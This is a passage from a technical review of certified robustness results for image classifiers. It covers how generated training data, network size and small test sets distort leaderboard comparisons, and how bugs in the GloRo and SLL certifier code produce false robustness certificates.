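Altstidl and colleagues also tested MTL-IBP, an interval method, at L-infinity 8/255. Adding generated images lowered its certified accuracy from 35.08% to 21.07% with 200,000 images (a preliminary figure) and to zero with 5 million. They conclude that MTL-IBP can't benefit from generated data, but the clean accuracies suggest a fault in the experiment. With 5 million generated images, clean accuracy was 94.6%, about the level of ordinary training, so the interval loss can have had almost no effect. Clean accuracy also depended mainly on the ratio of epochs to images. It was 79.3% with 260 epochs and 500,000 generated images, and 79.1% with 520 epochs and a million. Interval training raises the radius gradually from zero. If the code tied this increase to the size of the image pool, the radius would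 have stayed near zero in the runs with the most images. It is therefore still unclear whether generated data helps interval training.

Extra data also raises smoothing results. The 81% that Salman and colleagues certified in 2019 at L2 radius 0.25 drops to 73% without it. Which family leads at L-infinity 2/255 may also depend on extra data. Salman and colleagues are three points ahead of AD-CERT there when they use it, but interpolating between their results without it gives about 62% at the converted radius, three points behind AD-CERT. One-step denoising is also ahead of AD-CERT, but it uses a classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

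The leaderboard has no column for training data. A comment mentions generated images for LiResNet, LOT and SortNet, but not for LiResNet++, which ranks first at 36/255. With real images only, LiResNet++ would rank second, behind the LiResNet entry that used generated images. Altstidl and colleagues recommend reporting results with generated data for new methods, and separating entries that use generated data from those that don't in benchmarks.

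### Model size

The networks behind the records differ in size by a factor of about 30 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Dataset | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Interval training, usual seven-layer network | CIFAR-10 | about 17 million |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 68 million |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | about 121 million |
| One-step denoising | CIFAR-10 | 137 million (denoiser 50, classifier 87) |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 512 million |
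| BRONet | ImageNet | 86 million |
| One-step denoising and DensePure | ImageNet | 857 million (denoiser 552, classifier 305) |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 2 billion |

Two of these counts follow from the layer sizes. SortNet has six fully connected layers, and all but the last have 5,120 units. The seven-layer network normally has five convolutions with 64 or 128 channels, followed by a dense layer of 512 units that holds nearly all the parameters.

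On CIFAR-10, a larger network typically adds one to three points. Altstidl and colleagues enlarged a LiResNet from 6 blocks of 128 channels to 18 blocks of 256, which gave the blocks roughly twelve times as many weights. This added 1.1 points with real images and 1.5 with generated ones. Hu and colleagues gained 2.0 to 2.5 points with each larger LipNeXt. Size matters more on ImageNet, where LipNeXt gained seven points on 400 classes from a sixteenfold increase in size.

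Model size doesn't explain smoothing's lead on ImageNet. LipNeXt has more than twice as many parameters as DensePure, but its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is 45 points lower. A larger classifier doesn't always help within smoothing either. Hedayatnia and colleagues hold the CIFAR-10 record at radius 1.0 with a ResNet-110 of fewer than two million parameters, not counting the denoiser, while the 87-million-parameter transformer used in one-step denoising scores 11 points lower.

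Size could explain part of SortNet's lead over interval training at L-infinity 8/255, since SortNet is about seven times as large. But the networks work so differently that comparing them at equal size would reveal little. Interval-trained networks also have to be small enough for complete verification.

### Test images

Lipschitz papers usually certify the whole test set, which has 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 for ImageNet. Smoothing is too slow for that. Hu and colleagues note that most smoothing papers test at most 1,000 images, and on ImageNet they usually test 500, or 1% of the validation set.

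If a method certifies a share p of n randomly chosen images, the 95% sampling error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A result of 54% on 500 images has a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the result on the full validation set could plausibly be from 50% to 58%. A comparison between two methods has a larger error because both results can be off.

| Test images | Error of one result at 54% | Error of the difference between two such results |
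|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The next table applies this to leads on ImageNet. The assumed number of images is 500 for DensePure and the methods from 2019 to 2022, 1,000 for the published one-step results, 100 for Hedayatnia and colleagues, and 50,000 for the Lipschitz networks.

| L2 radius | Comparison | Lead | 95% error |
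|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | DensePure over one-step denoising, as published | 12.7 | 5.1 |
| 1.0 | DensePure over one-step denoising, rerun | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| 1.0 | DensePure over finetuning on bad errors | 3.0 | 10.3 |
| 2.0 | DensePure over the ensemble with diverse gradients | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 2.0 | DensePure over finetuning on bad errors | 2.2 | 10.5 |
| 2.0 | Ensemble with diverse gradients over one-step denoising | 0.9 | 4.9 |
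| 36/255 | LipNeXt over BRONet with generated data | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Only DensePure's leads over the older methods are larger than the sampling error. At radius 1.0, the entries from third to ninth place range only from 45% to 42.2%, and chance in the selection of test images could explain their entire order.

These errors are correct only if each paper drew its own random images. When two methods run on the same images, the error of the difference between them depends only on the images that one method certifies and the other doesn't. In the rerun at radius 1.0, DensePure certified 36 more of the 500 images than one-step denoising. If it certified 50 images that one-step denoising didn't, and failed to certify 14 that one-step denoising did, the error of its 7.2-point lead would be about 3.1 points instead of 6.0. Papers normally publish only the totals, so readers can't do this calculation.

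Some discrepancies are also too large for sampling error to explain. At radius 1.5, one-step denoising certified 38.1% in the original paper and 47.0% in the rerun. The 8.9-point difference is well above the 5.3 points that chance could explain, so the two tests probably differed in more than their images.

A larger test set doesn't remove variation between training runs. Altstidl and colleagues warn that a different random seed, learning-rate schedule or dropout setting can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. They trained each of their networks only once because a run took one to two days on an A100 graphics card. A larger test set also doesn't correct for tuning on the test images, which is common in interval training.

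### Soundness of the certificates

The proof behind a certificate assumes exact arithmetic and correct code. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in the public code for GloRo that lead to false certificates (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*).

The first is a bug that makes the computed Lipschitz constant far too small when a layer has very small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained a network on MNIST to 98.45% clean accuracy, with no training for robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the network behaves as before and its true Lipschitz constant stays practically the same. After enough repetitions, the GloRo code reported 98.42% certified accuracy at L2 radius 1.58. Within that radius, they found adversarial examples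 for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the code had certified, so at most about 13% of the images are both correctly classified and stable.

The second bug causes any image whose class scores are all equal to be certified at any radius, although the slightest change can break the tie. An attacker who knows the network can search for an image that gives every class a score of zero. Tobler and colleagues found such images for the MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks they tested. The bug should not affect published certified accuracy, because natural test images almost never produce exact ties.

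The third flaw is that rounding can make the computed Lipschitz constant exactly zero when the weights are extremely small, and the code then treats the network as perfectly stable.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. The certifier computes with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and they proved that it certifies only stable predictions. Some rounding problems remain outside the certifier. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks, so it can't recheck the convolutional networks on the leaderboards.

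They also replaced GloRo's power method, which approaches a layer's true Lipschitz constant from below. For a layer that doubles one direction and leaves the other unchanged, the true constant is 2. Starting halfway between the two directions, the power method gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.955 and 1.997. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose and approaches the constant from above. For the same layer, it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Stopping Gram iteration early therefore weakens the certificate but doesn't invalidate it.

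LiResNet++ uses GloRo's kind of bound in its convolutions. If the power method's estimate of the Lipschitz constant were 1% too low for each of the 12 residual blocks, the certified radii would be about 13% too large. The computed radius would then have to be about 41/255 to guarantee stability at 36/255, which would lower certified accuracy from 78.1% to about 76.6%. The error is negligible if the power method ran until it converged. Networks built from orthogonal layers don't need the estimate.

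GloRo's code is not the only code with such a problem. Hu and colleagues discovered that the public implementation of SLL produced layers that were not 1-Lipschitz. They contacted its authors and used a corrected version in their own tests of dense layers. Published figures for the largest SLL network have since changed:

| SLL, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
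| 2024 comparison | 73.3% | 65.8% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
| 2026 comparison | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |

Neither paper explains the change. Clean accuracy is the same and the gap grows with the radius, as one would expect if someone had corrected the same network's Lipschitz constant. If so, the error accounted for one point of certified accuracy at 36/255 and four points at 108/255.

Rounding errors could affect LipNeXt's certified results. Hu and colleagues trained it with bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%, and their paper doesn't give the precision used for certification. Rounding makes orthogonal matrices slightly non-orthogonal, and LipNeXt multiplies by dozens of them in a row. One could check the record by computing an upper bound on the norm of each final matrix at high precision and certifying the test images again.

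Tobler and colleagues reported the two bugs to GloRo's developers. Four months after their paper, the September 2025 copy of the leaderboard still lists GloRo at 58.4% and LiResNet++ at 78.1%, with no comment about the flaws. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues describes the flaws but does not mention anyone withdrawing or recomputing a record result because of them. The leaderboard also keeps entries with known defects. On its L2 board for MNIST, one paper still ranks fourth despite a comment warning that it certified images only against the runner-up class.

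None of this shows that the GloRo or LiResNet++ figures are wrong. The first and third flaws occur only with unusually small weights, which an attacker can create on purpose but normal training may never produce. An easy test would be to attack the certified images one by one, since a single success would prove a certificate false. The AutoAttack result for LiResNet++ is only a partial check, because the totals don't show whether the attack broke any certified image.
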